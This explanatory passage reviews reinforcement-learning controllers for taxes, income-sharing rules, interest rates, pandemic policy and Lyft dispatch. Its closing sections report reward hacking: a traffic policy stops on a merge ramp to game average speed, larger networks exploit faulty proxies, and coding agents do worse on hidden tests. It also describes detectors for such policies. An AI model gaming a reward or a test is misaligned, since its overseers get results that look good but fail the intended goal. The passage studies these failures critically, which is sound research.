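A coin given to the poorest worker therefore counts 1.5 times as much as a coin given to the second poorest, however wide the gap between them. Under the second objective, the poorest worker in A has about two-thirds of the total weight.

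In the simplified formula, the richest worker's coins add nothing to the score until the planner redistributes them. The formula also leaves out labour, so two tax schedules that leave workers with the same coins get the same score, even if one makes everyone work twice as hard.

### Training the planner and the workers together

The planner and the workers learn at the same time, using the same RL algorithm. The planner sets the rates, the workers act for a year, and the simulator collects the tax and shares it out. The planner's reward at each step is the change in welfare. The software runs 30 copies of the economy in parallel. After every 200 steps in each copy, it updates two neural networks, one for the planner and one shared by all the workers. The workers still behave differently because each has different skills and surroundings.

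This two-level learning is unstable because each new tax schedule changes which actions benefit the workers, and their new behaviour changes which schedule is best. The start of training is especially difficult because many actions require labour but few earn coins, so an untrained worker can learn to do nothing. High taxes make this more likely, and a planner can't learn much about taxation from idle workers.

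Zheng and colleagues stabilize training with curricula, which start with an easy version of the task and gradually make it harder. For the first 50 million steps there are no taxes, and the cost of labour rises gradually. Training then continues for another billion steps with taxes, whose maximum rate rises from 10% to 100%.

They also use entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for acting unpredictably:

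entropy = −(average of log π(a))

where π(a) is the probability that the policy gives to the action it takes. The planner's bonus starts high, so its tax rates are close to random and the workers learn to respond to many different schedules. As the bonus shrinks, the planner begins to choose rates that raise welfare. When the researchers reduced it too quickly, the planner never improved, partly because it was learning from workers who still behaved badly.

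### The Saez formula

The main baseline is a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. For income z, the best marginal rate is

rate = (1 − G) ÷ (1 − G + a × e)

G is the average welfare weight of people who earn more than z, scaled so the average for everyone is 1. It is low when the government cares mostly about the poor. The number a describes the shape of the income distribution around z. The elasticity e is the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1% more of each extra coin.

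Taxes should be lower when elasticity is high, because people then respond to a higher rate by earning much less. If G is 0.4 and a is 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a rate of 26%, while an elasticity of 3 gives 9%.

Those two elasticities come from the simulated economy with four workers. Zheng and colleagues got 0.87 when they estimated elasticity in the usual way, from incomes under different flat taxes. But when they tried many values in the Saez formula, welfare was highest at about 3. They attribute much of the gap to trade. If the planner taxes the most skilled builder more heavily, that worker buys less wood and stone. Prices fall, and the poorer workers who sell wood and stone earn less. The formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else.

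### How much better were the learned taxes?

In the 2020 paper's four-worker simulation, the learned planner scored 16% higher than the Saez formula on equality times productivity. Compared with no taxes, its taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%, so the product was about 31% higher.

The 2022 paper tests both objectives on more maps. Open-Quadrant has four connected areas with different materials. Split-World has two halves separated by water, and one half has no wood.

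| Economy | Workers | Gain over Saez, weighted utility | Gain over Saez, equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 100 | no significant difference | not tested |
| Open-Quadrant | 4 | over 8% | over 12% |
| Open-Quadrant | 10 | over 2% | 8.6% |
| Split-World, four versions | 10 | significant gain in each | significant gain in each |

In the one-step economy, workers only choose how many hours to work, and nobody trades. The Saez formula is optimal under these conditions, and the planner learned almost the same tax schedule. This is good evidence that the training works, at least in a simple case.

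Elsewhere, the planner did better on both objectives than all three alternatives (no taxes, US federal rates and the Saez formula), except that its lead over the US rates on equality times productivity was not statistically significant in the version of Split-World where the two middle-skilled workers start in the richer half. With ten workers, the US rates often did better than Saez on this objective, so a gain over Saez can overstate the gain over the best simple alternative. Percentage gains in weighted utility can also mislead because utility has no natural zero. Adding the same constant to everyone's utility would change the percentages even though the workers' situations stayed the same.

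The learned schedules look unusual. With four workers, the planner in the 2022 paper set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and its lowest on the brackets just below and above that range. Repeated training runs in the same economy gave similar schedules, but moving the skilled workers to another part of the map could change them a lot. Zheng and colleagues see this sensitivity as evidence that the planner adapts, though they can't explain the schedules intuitively. The sensitivity is also a good reason not to expect a schedule learned in one economy to suit another.

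### Shifting income to pay less tax

High-earning workers learned to alternate between years of high and low income. Suppose a schedule takes 40% of income up to 160 coins and 10% above that. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 128 in tax, while one who earns 20 and then 300 pays 86 on the same total.

Under the US federal rates, the same trick would raise the bill from 65 coins to 82, because the rates increase with income. Zheng and colleagues saw income shifting only under the Saez and learned schedules, both of which tax some high incomes at lower rates. The planner thus helped create the opportunity for avoidance, although its schedule still produced the highest welfare and collected the most revenue.

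The simulation gives workers no way to hide income, so they didn't cheat. A real tax office could discourage this kind of income shifting by taxing average income over several years, but the planner can only change the rates.

### What happened when people played

For the 2020 paper, the researchers recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Groups of four played a five-minute version of the game under each tax system, and each participant received $5 plus a bonus that depended on utility. The researchers chose one fixed tax schedule, called Camelback after its two humps, from those that had done well in simulation. They didn't retrain it, but they divided its income thresholds by three because people earned less than the simulated workers.

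On equality times productivity, Camelback did about as well as the Saez and US schedules, and significantly better than no taxes. On weighted utility, it did significantly better than all three. This is encouraging, but the game differed somewhat from the simulation. The researchers removed trading because none of their trading screens was easy enough to use, and they made walking and gathering free.

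They also excluded the 14 games, out of 125, in which the group earned less than 1,000 coins in total, after finding signs of connection problems and inactive players. Total earnings are part of the score and taxes can reduce them, so this rule could have affected the comparison. The two main results come from separate batches of games, one for each objective.

People behaved differently from the simulated workers. Some blocked others from reaching materials or trapped them in corners. Participants often earned less utility, even though the screen showed them how many more houses were worth building.

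### The main objections

Brookings' *Can AI model economic choices?* describes the simulated workers as "preternaturally rational", because they pursue money and leisure more thoroughly than any person would. Zheng and colleagues reply that rational behaviour is a useful benchmark, particularly for taxes, where the stakes are high and people face the same decision every year. They add that the method could work with less rational agents. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't make the tax rates suitable for real people.

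The economy is also tiny. Its workers can't train for a better job, look after a child or emigrate. Existing models of the US tax system calculate the tax due on each of a large sample of real returns and can vary thousands of details of tax law, while the AI Economist varies only seven rates. Zheng and colleagues accept that much more realistic simulations are necessary, and point out that the planner still performed best with ten workers. However, its lead over Saez was smaller on both objectives in that larger economy.

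Brookings sees more promise in the simulated workers than in the planner. Conventional models use estimates of behaviour from past research, so they become less reliable the more a reform differs from current law. Simulated workers that learn could help predict responses to larger changes, if someone could build a realistic enough simulation.

The baselines are another weakness. In 2020, the researchers used an elasticity estimated by regression in the Saez formula. In 2022, they used the value that produced the most welfare, which is a fairer test, and the gain with four workers was 12% instead of 16%. Other parts of the experiment had also changed, so the baseline may explain only some of the difference. Even the improved baseline has only one adjustable number, while the planner can change seven rates every year. A direct search for the best seven fixed rates would show whether RL is necessary,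 but the researchers didn't include one among the four systems they compared.

Finally, the designers choose what counts as welfare. Zheng and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the planner can pursue any objective a government prefers. They also warn that someone could use a future version to increase inequality and hide the decision behind an AI system's results. Publishing the code, as they have done, lets others see which formula produced a result, but people can still disagree about whether the richest person's coins should count for nothing.

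### Does the method escape the Lucas critique?

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data poorly predict the effects of a new policy, because people change their behaviour in response to it. Zheng and colleagues write that their method "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", since the simulated workers adapt to each tax schedule.

Within the simulation, this is largely right. Their own elasticity figures show the problem that Lucas described, because an estimate from past flat taxes gave poor results when they used it to set new ones. The learned planner doesn't depend on such an estimate. It tries a schedule and observes what the workers do. (Even then, the workers must have met enough similar schedules in training to respond well, which is one purpose of the random taxes.)

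The claim doesn't extend to a real economy. The simulated workers can change their behaviour, but their skills, dislike of labour and the value they place on money stay fixed. The researchers adjusted these settings until incomes under US tax rates roughly matched those of 2018. Many combinations of settings could produce that match but lead workers to respond differently to a new tax.

Suppose that people earn an average of 100 coins under a 30% flat tax, and that income follows the rule

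income = income without tax × (1 − rate)^elasticity

This observation fits an elasticity of 0.5 if people would earn about 120 coins without tax, and it fits an elasticity of 3 equally well if they would earn 292. If the tax rises to 50%, average income falls to 85 coins in the first case and to 36 in the second. A simulation that matches today's incomes could therefore still predict the effects of a reform very inaccurately.

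Real people can also respond in ways the simulation doesn't allow. Rawat calls the results "suggestive rather than decisive" partly for this reason, and partly because the ranking of tax systems depends on the welfare formula.

### Faster and larger simulations

Ponse, Plaat and colleagues at Leiden University independently tried to rerun the original code. In a week of training with four workers, they completed about 150 million of the billion steps, and the code often then ran out of memory. They don't report whether the planner was beating the Saez formula by that point.

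Ponse, Plaat and colleagues (2025) built a simpler version instead, which they describe in *EconoJax*. It has no map, so workers gather materials without walking to them. The program runs entirely on a graphics processor and trains 100 workers in about 13 minutes. With four workers, it was more than 2,400 times faster than the original, although the hardware and the simulated world were both different.

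The planner in EconoJax also maximised equality times productivity, using three brackets modelled on Dutch ones. Compared with no taxes, it made incomes more equal with little loss of productivity. Its rates usually rose with income, unlike those of the original planner, but some runs produced falling rates or an M shape. These results support the finding that a planner can learn a useful trade-off between equality and productivity, but not that it outperforms Saez taxes.

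After training, the planner kept tax rates steady from year to year. Ponse and colleagues think this is reasonable because neither the population nor its skills changed. The steady rates also suggest that a fixed schedule might have worked just as well. Ponse and colleagues stress that the results depend heavily on settings they chose by hand, and warn that someone could present an effect built into such a simulation as a real economic finding.

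Other researchers have simulated more of the economy. *EconGym* (2025), a collection of simulated economic tasks, criticises the AI Economist for its limited interaction between agents. Rawat describes TaxAI, a 2024 simulator based on US data, with up to 10,000 households that work, spend and save. In TaxAI, RL planners did better than a genetic algorithm and a conventional planning method, and households again learned to avoid tax.

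A 2025 planner tested in TaxAI reportedly raised income per person to four times the level under the Saez formula and 19 times the level under the 2022 US tax schedule. No change in tax rates could plausibly make a real country 19 times richer, so the size of the gain is better evidence of a problem with the simulation than of a better tax. Faster simulators make it easier to test how much a result depends on the settings, though they don't fix such problems. *JaxMARL-BC* (2026), a fast simulator for studying whole economies, cites speedups of 10 to 10,000 times for similar multi-agent RL software.

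### Language models as taxpayers

In some recent simulations, language models play the citizens being taxed. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 workers with skills and backgrounds based on US census data. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. Each worker chooses how many hours to work a week, from 0 to 100. Another copy of the same model acts as the planner and sets seven tax rates, each of which it can change by up to 20 percentage points per tax year.

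Karten and colleagues call the method "in-context" RL. They give the language model a prompt that lists earlier tax rates and the welfare that followed, with an instruction to look for better rates, and they don't retrain it. When tax years were long enough for the workers to adapt, the planner reached about 90% of the welfare they calculated for the optimum, compared with 62% when tax years were very short. In the abstract, they claim that the planner improved on the Saez formula, but in their list of contributions they claim only that it achieved similar welfare. In another version, the workers vote on who should be the planner.

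*TaxAgent* (2025) also uses a language model to set taxes and reports a better social outcome than with three other systems, including the Saez formula.

Language-model citizens may not answer the objection that simulated workers are too rational, because their opinions come from the prompts. In one version of *LLM Economist*, a worker loses utility when the model judges that its character would be dissatisfied with the tax. The researchers intended a rate that is wrong by one bracket to halve utility. The planner can therefore raise welfare considerably by choosing taxes the characters would like.

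Karten and colleagues show that the starting incomes in their simulation closely match the census. As with the AI Economist, this match doesn't test how people would change their hours under a new tax. Language models also learn about people from existing text, most of which describes life under past and present tax systems. The problem Lucas raised applies here too, because a model's predictions of how an entrepreneur reacts to taxes may not hold under a schedule that no country has tried.

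## What other economic objectives have been given to learned controllers?

The AI Economist uses a welfare formula that its designers chose themselves. Other researchers have taken their objective from the votes of the people affected, a central bank's targets, past government decisions, or the fares in a marketplace. Of these four objectives, only the one based on fares has been used to control part of a real economy.

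| Objective | What the controller maximises | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | expected votes for a sharing rule | a game with small cash payments |
| Official targets | minus the squared misses on inflation and unemployment | simulation |
| Lives and income | a weighted sum of health and the economy | simulation |
| Marketplace fares | drivers' expected future fares | Lyft and DiDi |

### Winning votes in an investment game

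Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind trained a policy to share out money in a way that people would vote for (*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, 2022). In each round of a four-player game, one player gets 10 coins and the other three each get the same number, between 2 and 10. Players choose how many coins to put into a common fund and keep the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a sharing rule divides it among the players.

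The rule affects how much people put in. With equal shares, a player who contributes one coin gets only 0.4 back, and contributions fell from round to round. Two other traditional rules reward contributors. Suppose the richest player puts in 5 of 10 coins, while the other three put in all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2:

| Rule | Payout to the richest player | Payout to each of the others |
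|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian (equal shares) | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian (in proportion to coins contributed) | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian (in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed) | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richest player loses money by contributing. In the experiments, the poorer players learned to contribute more under this rule, but the richest did not.

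Training takes far more games than people could play, so the researchers trained neural networks to imitate earlier players. They also wrote a formula for how each simulated player would vote between rules A and B:

probability of voting for A = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1.4 × (relative payout under A − relative payout under B)))

A player's relative payout is the payout divided by the coins that player starts each round with, added up over ten rounds. In earlier games, relative payout had predicted votes better than anything else. The policy's reward was the sum of the four players' probabilities of voting for it. An extra coin therefore wins more support when it goes to a poorer player. It raises the probability of a vote from 50% to 67% for someone who starts with 2 coins, but only to 53% for someone who starts with 10.

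The learned rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, except that it pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins. New groups of people played ten rounds under each of two rules and then voted:

| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated rational players | 57.2% |
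| Human referees | 62.4% |

The referees were 61 former players who had up to an hour's training and earned £2 for each vote. The rule trained on rational players gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, so the richest soon stopped contributing and everyone was worse off. This result supports the objection that the AI Economist's workers were too rational.

The preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) breaks down the 54.5% average by starting position. When the poorer players had only 2 coins each, the learned rule lost to the liberal egalitarian rule with 43.5% of votes, although the simulated players had predicted 51.3%. When everyone had 10 coins, it won 64.5%, compared with a predicted 51.9%. The simulated vote was therefore only a rough proxy for the real one.

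A rule that maximises votes can also sacrifice a minority. Here the richest player had some protection, because that player's vote counted towards the reward and the others needed that player's contributions. A minority with nothing the majority needs would have less protection. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger but consider it less acute here because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. They suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective, much as laws do.

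*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by some of the same researchers, adds that voting alone leaves out deliberation and representative leadership. It also warns that people may change their behaviour to influence a rule if they know that behaviour will be used to train it. One later method reduces the designers' role by starting from a random rule, collecting votes, retraining and repeating. After about seven rounds, it produced a rule more popular than strong alternatives designed by people.

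### Keeping a shared pool going

In a later game, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, replaced votes with the total that players took home:

reward = sum over all players and rounds of (coins received − coins returned)

A manager hands out coins from a pool of 200. Whatever the players return grows by 40% and refills the pool, up to its original size. Equal shares usually emptied the pool. Sharing in proportion to what each player had just returned worked better, but anyone who returned nothing received nothing from then on.

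The learned policy typically excluded such players for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. It produced about 150% more surplus than the proportional rule, with less inequality. The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitates it:

payout = w × equal share + (1 − w) × proportional share

w = (coins in the pool ÷ 200)²²

The weight w is 1 when the pool is full, 0.32 at 190 coins and 0.10 at 180, so the rule shares equally only when there is plenty. The rule matched the learned policy's surplus and was more equal. A retrained policy later produced a larger surplus than the simple rule, but players said they would rather play again under the simple one.

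People therefore did not prefer the policy with the highest reward. However, some of the preference may come from the explanations, since the researchers told players how the simple rule worked but gave only the aim of the learned policy. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the problem to simulated networks in which each participant is also a local pool.

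### Setting interest rates

Central banks already have published targets, which might seem to settle the question of what to reward. Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, base their reward on the US Federal Reserve's mandate to control inflation and unemployment:

r = −[(inflation − 2)² + 0.5 × (unemployment − 4.5)² + 0.1 × (change in interest rate)²]

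All figures are percentages, and each step lasts three months. If inflation is 4%, unemployment is 5.5% and the controller raises the interest rate by half a point, the reward is −(4 + 0.5 + 0.025), or about −4.5. The formula penalises unemployment of 3.5% as much as 5.5%, although few people would count low unemployment as a failure in itself. The mandate also doesn't specify the weights, which Wang and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary.

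The simulated economy is a linear model. It predicts the next quarter's inflation, unemployment and output from this quarter's values and the interest rate, then adds random shocks. Wang and colleagues fitted it to US data from 1955 to 2025 and compared nine RL methods with the Taylor rule, a standard formula for interest rates:

rate = neutral real rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

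The neutral real rate is the inflation-adjusted rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its sustainable level.

| Policy | Average loss per quarter |
|---|---|
| Best RL method | 11.27 |
| Taylor rule | 12.43 |
| Never changing the rate | 12.94 |

The best RL method was one of the simplest, a table of values for 1,512 possible states of the economy. Its loss was 9% below the Taylor rule's, but results varied so much between the 100–200 simulated runs that chance could explain the gap. Selecting the best of nine methods also makes a chance lead more likely.

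The Taylor rule's loss is only 4% lower than the loss from never changing the rate, which suggests that interest rates have little effect in this model. That may be a fault in the model. Central banks raise rates when they expect inflation to rise, so high rates and high inflation often occur together in the data, much as open cooling valves and hot rooms did in the hotel records.

Good policy also removes the evidence needed to estimate its effects, as *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) points out. If a shock would raise inflation by one point and the central bank raises rates just enough to prevent it, the data show rates moving while inflation stays still, and a simple regression would indicate that rates have no effect on inflation.

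A controller that misjudges the effect of interest rates can miss its inflation target. Suppose inflation is heading for 4% and the model predicts that each point on the interest rate lowers it by a quarter of a point. To reach 2%, the controller would raise the rate by 8 points. If the true effect is half a point, inflation falls to 0%, as far from the target as if the controller had done nothing.

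Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show how well a policy would work in a different economy, because they trained and tested their policies in the same fitted model. Rawat describes a stronger test by Hinterlang and Taenzer (2024), who trained interest-rate rules in a neural-network model of the US economy from 1987 to 2007. A linear rule cut the loss by more than 35% compared with common Taylor-style rules and with the rates the Federal Reserve actually set. A nonlinear rule cut it by 43%. In eleven other economic models, inflation and output also varied less under the learned rules than under the Taylor rules.

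Those tests make it less likely that the policy exploited a quirk of one model, though all eleven are simulations and the training data end before the 2008 financial crisis. Rawat also reports a 2025 study by Khundadze and Semmler of a simulated eurozone with a northern and a southern bloc. RL stabilised the economy at least as well as MPC on average, and did better when shocks hit the two blocs differently.

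We can be more confident in the direction of the improvements than in their exact sizes. According to *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, every numerical recommendation for an interest-rate rule changes with the modelling assumptions. The advice to raise rates when inflation rises does hold across models, but central banks already follow it. None of these RL controllers has set interest rates in an actual economy.

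### Weighing lives against income

Salesforce extended the AI Economist from taxes to pandemic policy. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a simulation that combines a standard model of how a disease spreads with an economic model in which lockdowns cause unemployment and reduce output. In simplified form, the reward is

r = α × health + (1 − α) × economy

No official document says what α should be, so the designers inferred it from past policy. They looked for the weight that would make governments' actual choices the best ones in the simulation. The scores in this example are invented:

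| Restrictions | Health | Economy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| Moderate | 60 | 80 |
| Strict | 80 | 40 |

Moderate restrictions score highest when α is between 0.25 and 0.67, and strict ones when it is above 0.67. If a government chose correctly, its choice therefore implies a range for α. This is useful because the designers don't have to decide for themselves how much a life is worth.

The method's weakness is that it attributes a government's mistakes to its values. Suppose a government gives health and the economy equal weight, so its α is 0.5, but wrongly expects moderate restrictions to achieve a health score of only 30. It would then choose strict restrictions, expecting 60 points from them and 55 from moderate ones. An analyst using the correct table would conclude that the government's α was above 0.67. A controller trained with that weight would choose strict restrictions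 even with an accurate forecast, although moderate ones would better serve the government's real priorities.

Such mistakes were likely early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments knew little about the virus. Legal limits, shortages of tests and political pressure also shaped their decisions, and the inferred weight reflects all of these. Errors in the simulation also distort the weight. If the simulation exaggerates how many lives a lockdown saves, a government that avoided one will seem to care less about health than it did.

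The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the aim of finding a better policy. If past policy was optimal under the inferred weight, no learned policy can score higher, so finding one that does would undermine the reason for using that weight. The designers can avoid this contradiction only by assuming that governments chose the best of a narrower set of options, such as fixed levels of restriction. Tacchetti and colleagues report that the learned policy was predicted to minimise deaths without an undue fall in employment, but that prediction comes from the same simulation.

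Salesforce's *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist* describes its simulation as a proof of concept that is "not designed to inform, evaluate, or develop real-world policy", and warns that the data may miss effects on vulnerable groups. Single totals for health and the economy also can't show who falls ill or who loses a job.

Salesforce commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which warned that officials might adjust the simulation until it supported what they already wanted to do. Salesforce therefore released its public demonstration without controls for changing the trade-off. It also required anyone who wanted the code to give their name, state their intended use, and agree to a code of conduct.

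### Matching drivers and riders

Ride-hailing companies must decide which driver to send to which passenger. Sending the nearest driver is a poor choice if another passenger nearby has no other driver available. Every few seconds, Lyft collects the waiting requests and available drivers, gives each possible pair a weight, and finds the set of matches with the highest total weight. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how Lyft used RL to set those weights.

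The reward is the trip's fare, or zero while a driver is idle. The controller estimates V, the amount an average driver at a given place and time will go on to earn. The weight of a match is

expected fare + (1 − p) × (γᵈ × V(destination) − V(current place))

Here p is the probability that someone cancels, d is the length of the trip, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose a driver's current location has a value of $80. One passenger would pay $20 to go to a quiet suburb, where the value is $60, and another would pay $15 to go downtown, where the value is $90. Ignoring cancellations and discounting, the suburban trip has a weight of $0 and the downtown trip has a weight of $25, so the controller favours the downtown trip despite its lower fare.

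After each match, the controller updates its estimate:

V(current place) ← V(current place) + α × (fare + γᵈ × V(destination) − V(current place))

Here α is the learning rate, not the weight in the pandemic simulation. If α is 0.1, the downtown trip raises the estimated value of the driver's starting place from $80 to $82.50. Because each trip updates the estimates, they follow the market as it changes. In Miami, they rose around New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and later fell back.

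The Chinese company DiDi had already used RL for dispatch. Azagirre and colleagues explain that earlier systems such as DiDi's learned values from past trips and updated them only after an extended period, such as a week. They describe Lyft's as the first documented ride-hailing system to learn from live matches. Unlike most "online" RL, it learned while serving real customers.

### How Lyft tested it

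Lyft tested the new method by switching whole regions between it and the old one, a design called a switchback experiment. If Lyft had used the new method for only half its passengers, the other half could have benefited too, because both halves would share any drivers the method moved to better places.

It chose the method for one block of time at random, used the other method for the next block, and reversed the order the following week. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch, so the blocks had to be longer than four hours, and the analysts discarded data from around each switch. The tests ran for about a month in 2021 and covered all of Lyft's regions:

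| Measure | Change with RL |
|---|---|
| Requests for which Lyft found no driver | −13% |
| Cancellations by riders | −3% |
| Rides with a five-star rating | +1% |
| Estimated revenue | more than $30 million a year |

Lyft then adopted the method everywhere. The revenue figure comes from the company's internal models. Lyft makes hundreds of millions of matches a year, so the gain per trip is modest, about 15 cents or less, though the total is large for a software change.

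### Do higher fares mean that everyone gains?

Azagirre and colleagues, most of whom worked at Lyft, conclude that drivers, riders and the company all benefited. The evidence is strongest for riders, because fewer of them failed to get a car. The researchers also report shorter waits and lower prices, but give no figures for either.

The published results don't include drivers' pay. The reward treats the fare as the driver's earnings, but the company keeps part of it, so drivers gain in proportion only if their share stays the same. Hourly pay can also fall even when total earnings rise. If fares rise by 2% and drivers respond by spending 5% more time on the road, average hourly earnings fall by about 3%. The experiment couldn't detect this response because it switched methods every few hours, while drivers decide over weeks or months whether the work is worthwhile.

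The total can also hide differences between riders. In the example, the passenger going to the suburb offers a higher fare but gets a lower weight, because the trip takes the driver away from busier streets. When drivers are scarce, people travelling to quiet areas may wait longer or get no car. The 13% improvement is an average over all requests, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

Revenue was a reasonable guide in this test because it rose mainly through extra rides. It would be a worse guide for a controller that could also set prices, because revenue can rise even when fewer people travel, if each pays enough more.

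## What happens when the measured objective differs from the intended one?

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes an RL policy that controls one of the cars that have to merge from a ramp onto a busier road in a highway simulation. The reward was the average speed of all the cars, although the intended objective was mainly to keep journeys short. Small neural networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop on the ramp and stay there, because a merging car slows the traffic behind it.

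Suppose that 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all 21 travel at 27 metres per second. If it waits, the other 20 travel at 30. Counting the wait as one hour gives:

| | Car merges | Car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 27.0 m/s | 28.6 m/s |
| Average time to travel 3 km | 111 s | 267 s |

Waiting on the ramp raises the reward by 6% but makes the average journey 2.4 times as long. The 20 highway drivers save 11 seconds each, while the driver on the ramp loses almost an hour. A stopped car lowers the average speed by a limited amount, however long it waits, but its journey time keeps growing.

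### Three kinds of error

Pan and colleagues sort faulty rewards into three kinds:

- **Wrong weights.** The proxy reward includes the right quantities but misjudges their importance. A heating controller might count a degree of discomfort as equal to 400 watts when the occupants would gladly pay for 4 kilowatts.
- **Wrong concept.** The proxy uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as average speed in place of journey time.
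- **Wrong scope.** The proxy covers only part of the system. If a city measures speeds only on its highways, a controller can improve them by pushing congestion on to local streets.

Wrong weights are the cheapest to fix, since the designers need only change a number. The other two may require new measurements.

### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues built nine such rewards in four simulations. They trained networks of different sizes on each one, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and then scored the policies on the intended objective. "Harm" in this table means that the score fell as the networks grew:

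| Simulation | Fault in the proxy reward | Error | Harm | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | too small a penalty for acceleration | weights | no | no |
| Traffic | too small a penalty for lane changes | weights | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed replaces journey time | concept | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed measured only near the merge | scope | yes | yes |
| Pandemic | too small a penalty for illness | weights | no | no |
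| Pandemic | political cost left out | concept | yes | yes |
| Video game | too little weight on smooth movement | weights | no | no |
| Video game | penalty for shooting added | concept | no | no |
| Insulin dosing | health risk replaces cost | concept | yes | no |

Five of the nine caused harm, and in four of those the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. On the ramp, for example, the policy switched from merging to never merging. Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions. They matter for testing because good results from smaller networks are a poor guide to how the next size up will behave.

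In the pandemic simulation, the policy could tighten, relax or keep the restrictions on a population modelled on Austin, Texas. Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, and so scored well on the proxy reward. The intended objective also included political cost, which was high because the restrictions came before the public could see many people falling ill. A health official might still prefer the larger networks' policies.

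Whether the insulin result is a failure depends even more on whose objective counts. Larger networks gave patients more insulin, which reduced their risk, but the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. Pan and colleagues scored this as harm, from the viewpoint of a patient who can't afford the safest treatment. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reused the simulation but made health the intended objective and cost the faulty proxy.

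Larger networks did not always lower the intended score. In the video game, larger networks penalised for shooting learned to manoeuvre better and survive longer, which also earned them more points. Some found a bug that froze the plane at the start, where it could survive without shooting. Larger networks also did no harm with the reward for smooth movement, but when Pan and colleagues trained a network for longer on that kind of reward, its score on the intended objective rose at first and then fell. In traffic, finer control over acceleration also lowered the intended score, with little change in the proxy.

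More capable systems don't always do worse, at least among language models. *SpecBench* (2026) evaluated coding agents on visible and hidden tests. All the models did well on the visible tests, but the stronger models' scores dropped less on the hidden ones. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less reward hacking in larger models, though the rate was still 11.9% with the best combination of model size and reward. But *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that in one environment, only models above a certain size hacked the reward. A stronger coding agent may better understand a written description of what its users want, but the traffic policy receives only a number, so extra capability can't help it work out what the designers meant.

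### Detecting a policy that has gone wrong

If operators can't always measure the intended objective, they might watch for unusual behaviour instead. Pan and colleagues turned this into a test in which a detector gets a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic.

Their detectors run the new policy and repeatedly ask how likely each policy would be to take each action in the same situation. One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance, which for a choice among separate actions is

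distance = ½ × Σ (√p − √q)²

where p and q are the two policies' probabilities for an action. If the trusted policy merges with 90% probability and the new one with 10%, the distance is 0.4. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never choose the same action. The detector then takes either the average distance over the run or the range from smallest to largest.

Each score below is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%.

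| Fault | Average distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 81% | 76% |
| Merge, speed measured only near the merge | 75% | 57% |
| Merge, speed replaces journey time | 55% | 71% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 89% | 74% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 60% | 88% |

Each detector works well on some faults and barely beats guessing on another. Operators who don't know which fault they have wouldn't know which detector to use. The test was also small, with 10 to 23 policies per row, and it was easier than real monitoring because it left out policies the researchers found ambiguous.

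A more basic problem is that these detectors measure how far behaviour departs from a trusted policy, not whether it does harm. BCOOLER, the controller for commercial cooling plants, saved energy partly by varying a temperature that the old rules kept fixed, so a detector that trusted those rules might have flagged the improvement. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) analysed 15,247 training episodes in 15 simulated environments. Its countermeasures reduced reward hacking by up to 54.6%, but the paper warns that changing conditions and the problems caused by false alarms make such reductions harder to achieve in practice.

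### When a good proxy stops being one

Average speed was a reasonable choice of reward. Laidlaw and colleagues simulated ordinary human driving on the same highway and found that higher speeds went with shorter journeys. Pan and colleagues found the opposite relationship among policies trained to maximise speed. The two results are compatible because human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so ordinary traffic contains almost no cases in which a higher average speed comes with longer journeys.

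Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as human driving or a plant's existing rules. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the intended objective in the situations that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy does worse than the base policy on the intended objective.

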